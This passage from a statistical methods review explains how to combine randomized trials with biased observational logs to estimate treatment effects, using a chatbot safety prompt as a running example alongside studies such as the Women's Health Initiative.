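| 20% | Effect only | Trial alone | 0.08–0.10 | 0.19–0.20 | 93–94% |
| 20% | Effect only | Joint | 0.00–0.01 | 0.09 | 96–97% |
| 40% | Effect and bias | Trial alone | 0.07–0.09 | 0.23–0.25 | 93–96% |
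| 40% | Effect and bias | Joint | 0.03–0.04 | 0.20–0.23 | 97% |
| 40% | Effect only | Trial alone | 0.08–0.09 | 0.23–0.24 | 94–95% |
| 40% | Effect only | Joint | 0.01 | 0.12 | 97–98% |

As the theory predicts, the logs helped most with traits that were not part of the bias. Standard errors for these traits fell by about half, which would otherwise take a trial four times as large. For traits that changed both the effect and the bias, they fell by only a little over a tenth. The conditions were favorable, because both functions were linear and the coefficients were large enough for the method to detect confounding in every run. If harm is rare, the penalty might set a small but real bias coefficient to zero, and the confounding would then distort the estimated effect.

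Ye and colleagues also combined the 697-patient trial of lung-cancer operations with data on 3,000 registry patients. The joint intervals were shorter than the trial's, and the penalty set the effect's terms for sex and for one tumor type to zero. The upper end of the trial's 90% interval for sex was close to zero, which is weak evidence of a difference between men and women, so the zero term for sex is not strong evidence that the operations' relative benefit is the same for both.

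Mao and colleagues let the effect and their omnibus function take any smooth shape. In simulations with 500 trial participants and 1,000 people in the logs, their estimates varied less than those from the trial alone, and the intervals had close to the intended coverage. But their calculation uses the logged outcomes and ignores who was treated, so the logs can make the estimate more precise only through the assumption that the omnibus function is smooth. Even logs in which nobody had the treatment could appear to help. The method is also suited only to a small number of continuous traits.

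### From a fitted function to a figure for each group

A company usually wants one figure for each group of users, but τ(x) gives an effect for every combination of traits. The group's effect is the average of τ(x) over its members. If τ(x) is curved, evaluating it at the group's average traits gives a different answer. In the chemotherapy study, the joint estimate is −10.2 points at the average tumor size but −9.1 points when averaged over the patients.

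The average should cover the people whom the decision will affect. Suppose 70% of all heavy users are on phones, compared with 50% in the trial. If the effect is −2.4 on phones and −1.6 on desktops, the average effect is −2.16 for all heavy users and −2.0 in the trial. Averaging over a million users does not remove errors in the coefficients, because every prediction uses the same coefficients. Brantner and colleagues also warn that analysts can search through many subgroups and report only the significant ones, which is a reason to choose the groups in advance.

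To estimate a proportional effect across groups, the company should average the groups' harm rates separately with and without the prompt, then take the ratio. The prompt reduces harm by 21.7% among heavy users and 13.2% among light users, an average of 17.4%. But if the groups are the same size, it reduces their combined harm by 19.2%, because heavy users account for more of the harm.

Even when the company averages correctly, the predictions can be wrong for a whole group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen with models trained on randomized data. Such models minimize error over everyone, and the penalties that keep them stable can shrink real differences between groups. Suppose a model pulled both groups' effects halfway toward the overall average of −1.25. It would predict −1.63 for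 heavy users and −0.88 for light users. The overall average would still be right, but the predicted benefit to light users would be 75% too large. Adding a group label to the model may not help, because the penalties can remove it, and training a separate model for each group leaves less data for each.

Persson and colleagues detect the problem by comparing a group's average prediction with the effect that the experiment finds for that group, and testing whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Subtracting the whole difference would remove the bias on average but add a lot of noise in small groups, so they subtract only part of it. They derive formulas for how much to subtract, based on the size of the estimated bias relative to its noise.

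For a single group, subtracting a share δ² / (δ² + s²) of the estimated bias minimizes the expected squared error, where δ is the group's true bias and s is the standard error of its estimate. For heavy users, δ is 0.375 points and s is about 0.87, so the ideal share is only 16%. Subtracting the full estimate would raise the typical error from 0.375 to 0.87 points, while subtracting 16% would lower it to 0.34. The company would have to estimate δ, so even this small improvement is optimistic.

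The same check works for a joint estimate, but subtracting the full difference from each group's joint estimate would return the trial's estimate and discard whatever the logs had added. Persson and colleagues applied their method to A/B tests from a large online travel platform and used a public advertising data set to study how it affects targeting. They find that correcting group figures can change which individuals a company treats, and can lower profits compared with using the original predictions. A company could therefore use corrected figures to report a safety measure's effect on each group, and check separately whether those figures improve its decisions about which users should receive the measure.

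## Weighting the trial against the logs

The joint methods gain precision only if the analyst has the right formula for the bias. Another family of methods needs no such formula. The analyst treats the log contrast as a second, possibly wrong estimate of the effect and averages it with the trial's estimate, giving the logs more weight the less biased they appear.

### The best weight if the bias were known

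Let w be the weight on the logs, so that the combined estimate for a group is

(1 − w)·τ̂ + w·ω̂

Let s be the trial's standard error, and treat the log contrast as free of noise, which is nearly true with a million users. The trial's estimate then misses the true effect by a random amount with variance s², and the log contrast misses it by b every time. The mean squared error of the combination is

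(1 − w)²s² + w²b²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (1 − w)s² = wb², and therefore

w = s² / (s² + b²)

With this weight w on the logs, the mean squared error is (1 − w)s², which is lower than that of the trial alone by a fraction w.

For heavy users, the trial's typical error s is 0.87 percentage points and the logs' bias b is 6.17, so the logs get 1.9% of the weight and combining the two lowers the typical error only to 0.86. For light users, the logs get 4.2% of the weight. If the logs' bias for heavy users were 0.5 points, the logs would get 75% of the weight and the typical error would halve to 0.43.

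With a bias of 6.17, the log contrast adds only as much information as the 40 heavy users per arm calculated earlier, which is little compared with the 2,000 per arm the company already has. With a bias of 0.5, it would add as much as 6,000 per arm. The logs therefore help when their bias is small compared with the trial's standard error, and they help less as the trial grows. If the company ran a trial four times as large, logs with a bias of 0.5 would get 43% of the weight instead of 75%.

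### Estimating the bias from the same trial

The company doesn't know the bias b and can estimate it only from the gap between the log contrast and the trial's result, ω̂ − τ̂, which has the same standard error as the trial. If the true bias were 0.5 points, the gap would fall between −1.2 and +2.2 in 95% of trials. The trial therefore can't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.5, where the logs should get a weight of 75%, from a bias of 2, where they should get 16%.

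One simple rule substitutes the gap for b in the formula. Another, called test-then-pool, combines the two sources if the gap is within 1.96 standard errors of zero and otherwise uses the trial alone. With a log this large, pooling amounts to using the log contrast alone. The table gives each rule's mean squared error for heavy users as a multiple of the trial's, assuming the trial's errors are normally distributed.

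| Bias in the logs (points) | Best weight, bias known | Gap used in place of the bias | Test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 6.17 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Bias in the logs does the most harm when it is moderate. A small bias has little effect on the estimate even if the logs get most of the weight, and a large one produces such a wide gap between the logs and the trial that both rules rely on the trial. A bias of two or three standard errors can spoil the estimate without being detected in the trial. With a bias of 2 points, the logs pass the test 36% of the time, and each time the company's estimate is off by 2 points.

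Simulations by Jung and Yang show the same pattern for the average effect. On one benchmark with 300 trial participants, the bias of the pooled data was 2.9 times the trial's typical error. Compared with using the trial alone, using the gap in the formula raised the mean squared error by 25%, and test-then-pool doubled it. With 3,000 participants, the same confounding was easy to detect. Using the gap then did only 3% worse than the trial alone, and test-then-pool did no worse.

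### Shrinking many groups together

A single gap is a poor guide to the bias, but an analyst with many groups has many gaps. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, build on a result that Charles Stein published in 1956: pulling several noisy estimates toward a common point can reduce their total error. Here the trial's estimate for each group moves toward the log contrast for that group. The average squared gap equals s² + b², which is the denominator of the best weight, so they replace the denominator with the squared gaps themselves, summed over the groups:

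w = Σ dₖsₖ² / Σ dₖ(ω̂ₖ − τ̂ₖ)²

Here dₖ is the importance of group k, such as its share of users. They prove that, given the transport assumption, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the trial alone, whatever the biases are, if

4 × (largest dₖsₖ²) ≤ Σ dₖsₖ²

The condition requires at least four groups, so a company comparing only heavy and light users can't rely on it. Rosenman and colleagues also propose a version in which the weights vary by group, depending on how noisy each group's estimates are.

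The guarantee covers the total error over all groups, but the error in their average can still increase. Suppose the company splits its 4,000 heavy users evenly across ten regions, and the bias is 6.17 in each. The regional standard errors are about 2.7 points, so the condition holds. Shrinkage would reduce the total squared error across the regions by about a tenth. But it would move every region's estimate toward the same wrong value, and the average estimate would be about −1.0 instead of −2.0. If the company averaged the ten regions to get one figure for heavy users, that figure's typical error would be 1.4 points, compared with 0.87 for the trial alone. Shrunken estimates may be reasonable for comparing many small groups, but the company should take the overall effect directly from the trial.

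Earlier shrinkage estimators could only mix the trial and observational estimates, which left them less stable when the trial was very small. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) also shrinks the estimates toward zero. Its simulations use the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone therapy that included both a trial and an observational part. The drawback for a safety measure is that shrinking toward zero makes a real benefit in a small group look smaller.

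These methods require the analyst to define groups in advance. The shrinkage tree of Gu and colleagues (2023) instead finds the groups with a decision tree, then weighs the trial against the observational data within each group. Jung and Yang class it among the methods that need no model of the bias but accept some bias in return for lower variance, so moderate bias remains a danger.

### Weights that can drop the logs entirely

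The simple formula always gives the logs some weight, however bad they are. That weight also stays erratic in large samples. If the logs were unbiased, the gap and the trial's standard error would shrink together as the trial grew, so the logs' weight would never settle at 100%.

Cheng and Cai (2021), in *Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects*, choose a separate weight for each value of the traits by minimizing

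(estimated variance of the combination) + penalty × |w| × (gap)²

Because the penalty depends on the absolute value of w, the best weight can be exactly zero. With a suitable penalty, the method provably drops biased logs with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, and gives unbiased logs the most efficient weight. The method sets the penalty by comparing the combined estimates with trial estimates from held-out participants.

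In Cheng and Cai's simulations with unbiased observational data, the combined estimate had a mean squared error 83% to 88% lower than the trial's. They then gave the method badly wrong models, which biased the observational estimate. With about 80 trial participants, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 65% to 71% of the time at four of the five trait values they checked. Coverage at those values rose to between 86% and 89% with 400 participants, and to at least 94% with 800. Even these results may overstate the method's performance, because they set the penalty using another 20,000 people, including about 1,600 trial participants whom a company with only 80 would not have.

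Their analysis of the Women's Health Initiative shows what can go wrong with real data. Hormone therapy was associated with a 23% higher hazard of coronary heart disease among 9,825 women in the trial (p = 0.08), but a 25% lower hazard among 29,260 women in the observational study (p = 0.05). Despite this conflict, the procedure set the penalty to the smallest available value. For many women with low predicted effects, it gave the observational data more than 90% of the weight, and the combined estimate showed a mild protective effect where the trial alone showed little difference. Heart disease was probably too rare for the bias within groups to be detected even with this trial, and rare harms from a chatbot would pose the same problem.

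Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, choose one weight for the average effect by cross-validation:

1. Split the trial into, say, five parts.
2. For each candidate weight, combine four parts of the trial with all the logs.
3. Compare the result with the estimate from the fifth part, and repeat until each part has served as the check.
4. Keep the weight with the smallest average squared difference, and apply it to all the data.

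A well-known study of job training, in which the observational data supply extra untreated people, illustrates the method. The chosen weight on the observational data was almost always zero without adjustment for background traits, but averaged 0.77 with it. The method thus gave the observational data substantial weight only when adjustment had improved the comparison, although the weight varied with how the researchers happened to split the trial.

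Splitting the trial adds no information about the bias. In the simplest case, with five equal parts and no traits, algebra shows that the score depends on the logs only through the squared gap between the log contrast and the whole trial's estimate, which is the same noisy gap as before. Yang, Lin and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trial participants, however biased the logs are. They also prove that, without covariates, no method in a broad class of robust combinations can guarantee a faster rate. The method therefore limits the error that biased logs can add, but at a given trial size it can still be less accurate than the trial alone.

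### Intervals that cover too rarely

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that the analyst chose the estimator before seeing the data, but test-then-pool uses the data to choose it. With a bias of 2 points for heavy users, the 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 61% of the time. With a bias of 0.5, it would do so about 6% of the time, even though the estimate is more accurate than the trial's, because the logs usually pass the test and the interval then extends only 0.12 points either side of a number that is wrong by 0.5.

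In *Elastic integrative analysis of randomised trial and real-world data for treatment heterogeneity estimation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) propose a version of test-then-pool with a confidence interval whose stated coverage is closer to its true coverage. They write the effect as a formula with unknown coefficients, estimate these from the trial, and test whether the same coefficients fit the observational data. If the misfit exceeds a threshold, they use only the trial. A threshold that lets in more observational data reduces error more when the bias is small but increases it more when the bias is moderate, so they pick the threshold with the lowest predicted mean squared error at the estimated bias.

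The interval allows for every bias that the data leave plausible. Each bias gives its own lower and upper limits, based on how the estimator would vary under it, and the interval runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. If the misfit is very large, the ordinary interval from the trial replaces it. Testing on half the data and estimating on the other half would not solve the problem, because biased data would still pass the test some of the time.

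They simulated trials of about 620 people with 2,000 observational records:

| | Trial alone | Always pool | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, no confounding | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Coverage, moderate confounding | 94% | 66% | 95–96% |
| Coverage, strong confounding | 94% | 3–4% | 94% |
| Interval width, no confounding | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Interval width, moderate confounding | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

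The correction removes most of the precision gained by pooling. If the observational data are sound, pooling cuts the width of the interval by more than half, but the elastic interval is only 11% narrower than the trial's. Under moderate confounding, the elastic interval is slightly wider than the trial's, so a company that wanted a valid interval would have done just as well using the trial alone.

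Yang, Gao and colleagues also returned to the trial of chemotherapy after lung-cancer surgery, this time with death within three years as the outcome. The elastic estimates match the pooled ones, so the registry evidently passed the test, though a trial this small could easily miss a bias. In the pooled analysis, chemotherapy reduced the risk of death by a further 2.6 percentage points for each additional 1.7 cm of tumor size (95% interval 0.9 to 4.3). The elastic analysis gives the same estimate, but its interval runs from a further reduction of 8.4 points to an increase of 3.2.

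Cheng and Cai use a simpler repair that adds the square of w times the gap to the estimated variance, which improved coverage in their simulations. But the gap is rarely zero even when the logs are unbiased, so the intervals are wider than necessary when the logs would be most useful.

### Using the logs only to make predictions

All of these methods put logged outcomes directly into the estimate, which is how the bias gets in. Jung and Yang instead use the logs to predict outcomes, and rely on the trial's randomization to cancel any errors in the predictions. Let q(x, 1) and q(x, 0) be the predicted outcomes with and without the measure, and let e be the probability of treatment in the trial. Each participant gets the score

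q(x, 1) − q(x, 0) + T·[Y − q(x, 1)] / e − (1 − T)·[Y − q(x, 0)] / (1 − e)

The first difference is the predicted effect, and the other two terms correct it with what happened in each arm. For heavy users, a model trained on the logs would predict harm rates of 10.67% with the prompt and 6.5% without it, a harmful effect of +4.17 points. The trial's rates are 7.2% and 9.2%, so the average score is

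4.17 + (7.2 − 10.67) − (9.2 − 6.5) = −2.0

Errors in any set of predictions cancel exactly, provided that the analyst fits the predictions using data from people other than the participants being scored. The scores become less noisy if the predictions are good and noisier if they are bad, so Jung and Yang blend a model trained on the logs with one trained on the trial and choose the blend that minimizes the variance.

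They also use the logs to correct for chance differences in who joined the trial. If the trial happened to enroll too many people with large predicted effects, its average would be off. They therefore add a multiple of

(average predicted effect in the logs) − (average predicted effect in the trial)

This difference is zero on average if the two populations have the same mix of recorded traits. Otherwise the analyst has to reweight the logs to match the trial, and wrong weights introduce bias. In one set of simulations, poor weights reduced coverage of the 95% intervals to as low as 76%. Coverage returned to between 94% and 96% after Jung and Yang adjusted the weights so that the average predicted effect was the same in the trial and the logs. This second use of the logs added little in most of their designs, because it removes only noise from differences in effects between people.

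To estimate group effects, they regress the scores on the traits and the log model's predicted effect. The trial determines the coefficient on that prediction, which can be negative if the logs rank the groups in the wrong order. They fit several versions that borrow different amounts from the logs, including none, and keep the one that does best on held-out data. With 3,000 participants, nearly all of the improvement over the trial alone came from adding the log model's prediction to the regression. With 300, most of it came from the reduction in noise.

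Jung and Yang varied the confounding and measured the resulting bias in the logs in standard deviations of the true effects across people. With almost no bias, simple pooling, shrinkage and test-then-pool all beat their method, because logged outcomes are then as good as trial outcomes and far more numerous. With 3,000 participants, pooling fell behind their method at a bias between 0 and 0.25 standard deviations for the average effect, and between 0.25 and 0.5 for group effects. With 300 participants, it fell behind for group effects between 0.5 and 0.75. At the heaviest confounding, shrinkage and test-then-pool never beat the trial alone on the average effect, and with 300 participants their error was 1.16 to 2.16 times the trial's. In the running example, the typical bias is more than six standard deviations of the effect, far above the levels at which pooling fell behind.

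The prediction-powered method also gives valid intervals for the average effect without the elastic method's worst-case calculation. These intervals covered the truth 94% to 96% of the time and were 63% to 99% as wide as the trial's intervals. With this method, however, even perfect logs help only to the extent that recorded traits predict outcomes.

That limit can be severe for rare harms. Suppose the company could predict perfectly from the logs which heavy users were in distress. Most distressed users would still come to no harm within 30 days, and the company could not tell from the logs which of them would. Adjusting for distress would reduce the squared error of the estimated effect for heavy users by only about 8%, as much as adding some 330 heavy users to the 4,000 in the trial. The larger gains in the simulations were for outcomes that the recorded traits predicted much better.

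## Testing for hidden confounding and bounding it from below

A company can also use the gap between the log contrast and the trial's estimate to test whether the logs are biased and to put a lower bound on the bias. It might want to know this even if it never combines the two sources, for example because it hopes to use the logs to study teenagers, whom its trial did not enroll.

### What a disagreement proves

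The simplest test is the one that test-then-pool uses, applied to each group. It divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (ω̂ − τ̂) / √(s² + s_log²)

Here s and s_log are the standard errors of the trial's estimate and the log contrast, and a value of z beyond ±1.96 counts as evidence of bias. In the running example, the bias is 6.17 points for heavy users (about seven standard errors) and 2.80 points for light users (nearly five), so the company's trial would detect both almost every time.

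*Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (Cui and Yang, 2026) turns this into a single test for many groups. It groups trial participants by how likely people with their traits were to receive treatment in the observational data, compares each group's average predicted effect with its trial result, and sums the squared z values. If the predictions are right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group. The observational data must be much larger than the trial, so that noise in the predictions is negligible. With two groups, a sum above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level, and the company could expect a sum above 70.

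Such a result proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The logs may have a hidden confounder, transport may fail, the trial may have lost track of some participants, or the logs may record harm differently than the trial does. If the log contrast comes from a model, the model may also fit badly. Cui and Yang propose a two-stage procedure to distinguish poor fit from confounding.

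Comparing overall averages can also raise a false alarm, because the averages can differ when the populations do. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) tests for confounding this way, comparing one mean from each source. The prompt's average effect is −1.25 points in a trial with equal numbers of heavy and light users, but it would be −0.65 in unconfounded logs with 90% light users. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) warns that such a mismatch can even reverse the direction of the effect when the observational method is working correctly. Comparing the two sources within each group of users avoids this problem for recorded traits.

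### Why passing the test does not clear the logs

The test has 80% power to detect a bias of 2.8 standard errors. That is about 2.4 points for heavy users, which is larger than the prompt's effect, and 1.6 points for light users, which is more than three times the effect. The test would miss a bias of +2.0 points 36% of the time. A bias of that size would make the logs show no effect on heavy users, and the company might conclude that a useful prompt did nothing. Detecting a bias of 0.5 points with 80% power would take about 47,000 heavy users per arm.

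Testing more groups at once makes a bias in any one of them harder to find. If heavy users were one of ten groups and the only one with a bias, the chi-squared test would reach 80% power at a bias of about 3.5 points. Cui and Yang also offer a version based on the largest gap, which is more sensitive to a bias confined to one group. With a standard correction for ten comparisons, a test of that kind would reach 80% power at about 3.2 points.

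The company could instead assume that the bias is outside stated limits and look for evidence that it is within them. Fawkes and colleagues call this an equivalence test and distinguish it from a falsification test, which starts from the opposite assumption. Regulators use equivalence tests to check that a generic drug works like the original. But Fawkes and colleagues prove that no equivalence test can work here if traits vary continuously and the bias can vary with them in any way. However small the bias seems, it could be large for a range of traits so narrow that the trial is unlikely to include anyone in it.

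An equivalence test is possible for the average bias in a broad group, but it requires a large trial. Showing that the bias for heavy users is within half a point of zero would take about 51,000 of them per arm, even if the true bias were zero. The company needs only 2,950 per arm to detect the effect itself, so a trial large enough to show that the logs have so little bias would leave little reason to use them for heavy users.

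### How strong the confounding must be

Most logs have some confounding, so a test for any confounding at all will reject nearly all of them once the trial is large enough. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, instead estimate how strong the confounding must be at a minimum. They measure its strength with the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how much a hidden trait u can change the odds of treatment:

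1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given x and u) / (odds of treatment given x) ≤ Γ

The sensitivity parameter Γ measures how badly the assumption of no hidden confounding may fail, and Γ = 1 means there is none. The odds of treatment are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. Among heavy users, the odds of having the prompt on are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for those in distress and 0.36/0.64 = 0.56 overall, a ratio of 2.67. The corresponding ratio for heavy users not in distress is 1/2.25. The true Γ is 2.67 because 2.67 is larger than 2.25.

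Each value of Γ allows a range of effects. For an outcome as rare as this one, the harm rate that untreated users would have had with the prompt can be anywhere from 1/Γ to Γ times the rate among treated users, and the same holds in the other direction. The most protective effect that the logs allow for heavy users is therefore, in percentage points,

[0.36 × 10.67 + 0.64 × 10.67 / Γ] − [0.64 × 6.5 + 0.36 × 6.5 × Γ]

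At Γ = 1 this is the log contrast, +4.17. It falls to zero at Γ = 1.64. De Bartolomeis and colleagues call that Γ the critical value, meaning the weakest confounding that could explain away the apparent harm.

The trial supplies the other number, a lower bound on the true strength of the hidden confounding. For a given Γ, the test rejects if the trial's estimate lies outside the allowed range by more than chance would explain. The analyst starts at Γ = 1 and raises it until the test no longer rejects. That value of Γ is the lower bound, with 95% confidence in large samples. If it exceeds the critical value, the analyst discards the observational result. The table assumes that the trial's estimates equal the true effects.

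| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| True strength of confounding, Γ | 2.67 | 4.75 |
| Critical value | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Lower bound from the trial | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| Discard the log result? | Yes | No |

The procedure keeps the light-user result, although the logs show harm of 2.30 points and the prompt actually helps. When both estimates come from the same group and the log is very large, the lower bound exceeds the critical value only if the trial's interval lies entirely on the opposite side of zero from the log contrast. The interval for light users includes zero. Comparing the two estimates within the same group therefore adds nothing to what the trial alone shows about whether the prompt helps. The comparison could add something for a group that the trial alone cannot assess, if the company is willing to assume that confounding there is at least as strong as the bound.

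The bound can be loose even with an unlimited trial. For heavy users it would rise only to 2.10, because distress makes harm more likely but far from certain, and the model allows for a hidden trait that predicts harm much better than distress does. De Bartolomeis and colleagues show that the bound approaches the true strength if the hidden trait fully determines the outcomes, and stays at 1 if the trait is unrelated to them. Their method also requires transport, so a transport failure can look like confounding, and it cannot detect biases that cancel out on average.

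The researchers tried the method on the Women's Health Initiative, whose trial and observational study gave conflicting results on whether hormone therapy protects against heart disease and stroke. One suspected reason is that many women in the observational study had been taking hormones for years before the study began. The researchers ran the analysis with and without these women.

| | Heart disease, with past users | Heart disease, without | Stroke, with past users | Stroke, without |
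|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value | 1.164 | 1.017 | 1.172 | 1.017 |
| Lower bound | 1.224 | 1.009 | 1.207 | 1.052 |
| Discard the result? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A test for any confounding would have discarded all four results. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that their verdicts match what epidemiologists believe, including that some confounding remains for stroke. But the one result that passes does so by 0.008, and its critical value of 1.017 means a hidden trait that changed the odds of treatment by 2% could explain it away.

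### Bias in small subgroups

If the logs overstated the effect by three points for heavy users and understated it by three for light users, a test of the average would find no bias. Testing each group separately would usually reveal both errors, but analysts often don't know which groups to check. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether the log contrast is within a tolerance δ of the trial's effect for every combination of traits.

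The test computes the same signal of the effect that experimental grounding uses for each trial participant, then subtracts the log contrast for people with the same traits, shifted by up to δ in either direction. A neural network chooses the shifts that make the remainders look as much like noise as possible. To measure this, the test splits the trial in half and multiplies each remainder in one half by each remainder in the other, giving more weight to pairs of people with similar traits. The products average zero if the remainders are pure noise. If similar people tend to have remainders of the same sign whatever shifts the network tries, some subgroup must have a bias larger than δ. The smallest δ that the test does not reject is a lower bound on the largest bias in any subgroup.

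A simple version for the running example subtracts 1.96 standard errors from each gap. The lower bound on the bias would be about 4.5 points for heavy users alone and 3.5 for the average over both groups. The true biases are 6.17 and 4.48.

The researchers tested their method on data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, using a fifth of them as the trial. When they added a bias of 60 dollars to one subgroup, the lower bound stayed close to 60 even when that subgroup was only about 14% of the observational data, while a test of the average lost much of its power. This case was favorable because the bias was twice the size of the effect they had added. The method also raised false alarms when the shifts were chosen using a linear function, because the true pattern of bias was not linear. It worked best when given only the three traits that shaped the bias, but an analyst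 would not usually know which traits those are.

### The Women's Health Initiative by subgroup

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then returned to the Women's Health Initiative to ask whether bias could explain away the benefit of hormone therapy that its observational study showed in younger women. Current guidelines hold that the therapy lowers the risk of heart disease in women under 60 who are within 10 years of menopause. The trial of 16,608 women had too few cases in this group to show a benefit, and its average result, dominated by older women, suggested harm.

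The estimated benefit was 0.32, so a bias of that size would cancel it. The paper gives no unit, but the outcome is whether a woman developed heart disease within seven years, so these are probably percentage points. The subgroup test gave a lower bound on the bias of 0.25 and the test of the average gave 0.11, both below 0.32, so the procedure keeps the observational result. Both tests rejected the study when the tolerance was zero.

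The bound of 0.11 means that the study's average error is at least about a third of what would cancel the benefit. The bound of 0.25 means that the error in some subgroup is at least three quarters of that amount, so an analyst who checked only the average would have trusted the data too much. The actual bias could still be well above 0.32, so these bounds do not prove that the benefit to younger women is real. Even a bound above 0.32 would not have proved the benefit spurious, because the subgroup bound applies to whichever women have the largest bias, and they may not be the younger ones. The agreement with current guidelines is encouraging, but it is one case in which the researchers already knew the accepted answer.

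### Confounding, selection or transport?

A company that finds a bias will want to know its cause, because the remedies differ. It could record more about users if the cause is confounding, or recover missing users if the logs leave some out. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, look for clues in where the bias is largest. A hidden trait that strongly affects who gets treated makes treatment harder to predict from recorded traits. If the trait is a confounder, the bias should therefore be largest among the kinds of people whose treatment is hardest to predict. The method estimates the bias for treated people with each combination of traits, then checks whether its size rises with the errors in predicting three things:

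| Cause of the bias | Being in the analysis | Being treated | Having the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport failure | No relation | No relation | Rises |
| Confounding | No relation | Rises | Rises |
| A hidden trait affects who is in the analysis | Rises | No relation | Rises |
| Treatment and outcome affect who is in the analysis | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls |

In the running example, the confounding bias in the treated users' harm rate rises from 1.95 points among people who use the chatbot for one hour a day to 3.25 points at two and a half hours and 3.47 points at four hours. The share of users with the prompt on also rises, from 24% to 30% to 36%, which makes it harder to predict who has it.

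But the pattern could arise without confounding. Suppose heavy users of the chatbot are more likely to explore its settings, for reasons unrelated to distress, and also differ more from the trial's participants. A transport failure would then look like confounding. The proofs rule out such coincidences by assuming that the probabilities of treatment, outcome and selection vary independently from one kind of person to another. They also assume a single yes-or-no hidden trait unrelated to the recorded ones, whereas distress in the example is more common among heavy users. Demirel and colleagues report that the patterns also appear in simulations with a continuous hidden trait, but their main simulations used trials of 50,000 people. The method also doesn't cover errors in recording outcomes, which are likely in chatbot logs.

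In the Women's Health Initiative, the researchers found the pattern they expected from selection by treatment and outcome. Women who started hormones before the study and had a heart attack soon afterward were unlikely to be in its treated group, which made the therapy look safer. When the researchers counted only women who started shortly after enrolling, two of the three relations weakened, but the relation with outcomes did not. They suggest that a transport failure remained. This reading is hard to test, because almost any pattern is compatible with the last row of the table. In a stronger check, they created confounding on purpose by hiding age and menopausal status. The relations with treatment and outcomes both strengthened, as predicted.

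The 2023 analysis of the same study had treated the time since starting hormones as a hidden confounder. The two accounts describe much the same problem, and the remedy in both is to exclude past users.

### Comparing trials with each other first

A company with several trials can check transport before it tests the logs. Armendariz and Huber (2026), in *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies*, first test whether the average effect for people with the same recorded traits is the same in every trial. Confounding cannot explain a difference between trials, so any difference must come from something unrecorded that changes the effect. If the effects match, the analyst compares them with estimates from the observational data and attributes any difference to confounding.

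The method can handle many recorded traits. It uses machine learning to predict outcomes and estimate the probability of each combination of treatment and data source, then corrects the predictions with observed outcomes, much as the prediction-powered method does. It also requires overlap, so it cannot use logs in which a fixed rule assigned the measure.

Armendariz and Huber simulated data with 100 recorded traits. On average, half of the data was randomized. The table shows how often the randomized and observational data differed at the 5% significance level.

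| Effects differ between sources | Confounding | 500 people | 2,000 people | 8,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| No | Yes | 73% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 90% | 100% |

The test raises too many false alarms in small samples. It does worst when both problems are present, because in these simulations confounding raised the test statistic while the difference in effects lowered it. With 500 people, the test could barely distinguish data with both problems from data with neither. With the larger samples, the test can detect a disagreement but not its cause, which is why the first step matters.

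To illustrate that step, Armendariz and Huber tested whether aspirin's effect on death or dependency after a stroke differed between countries, using a trial of 18,189 patients in 31 countries. The result depended on how they handled rare kinds of patients, who receive very large weights. Excluding patients with estimated probabilities below 5% gave p = 0.046, which suggests that the effects differ, but raising the cutoff to 10% gave p = 0.706. The first result is weak evidence because it rests partly on a few heavily weighted patients and the test rejects too often in simulations. The second uses only 9,349 patients, so it does not establish that the effects are the same.

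For a chatbot company, the first step could easily miss a real difference. Suppose it runs the trial in two countries, with 4,000 heavy users in each, and 40% of heavy users are in distress in one country and 20% in the other. The prompt's effect is −2.0 points in the first and −1.0 in the second, but a direct comparison would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. The trials could also agree because distress is equally common in both countries, though not among the users in the logs. In either case, the company would go on to the second step and attribute to confounding a gap that comes partly from a difference in the prompt's effect.

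## Bounding the effect when the bias cannot be pinned down

A trial can show that the logs are biased by at least a certain amount. To use the logs in an estimate, a company needs the opposite, a limit on how large the bias could be. The simplest is a single number B, with the bias somewhere between −B and +B. The effect then satisfies

ω(x) − B ≤ τ(x) ≤ ω(x) + B

For heavy users in the running example, the log contrast is +4.17 percentage points, so with B = 6.5 the logs allow any effect from −2.3 to +10.7. If the trial's estimate equals the true effect, its 95% interval runs from −3.7 to −0.3. The two ranges overlap from −2.3 to −0.3, which is 40% shorter than the trial's interval. This combined interval keeps the trial's 95% coverage if B is large enough and the log contrast has almost no noise.

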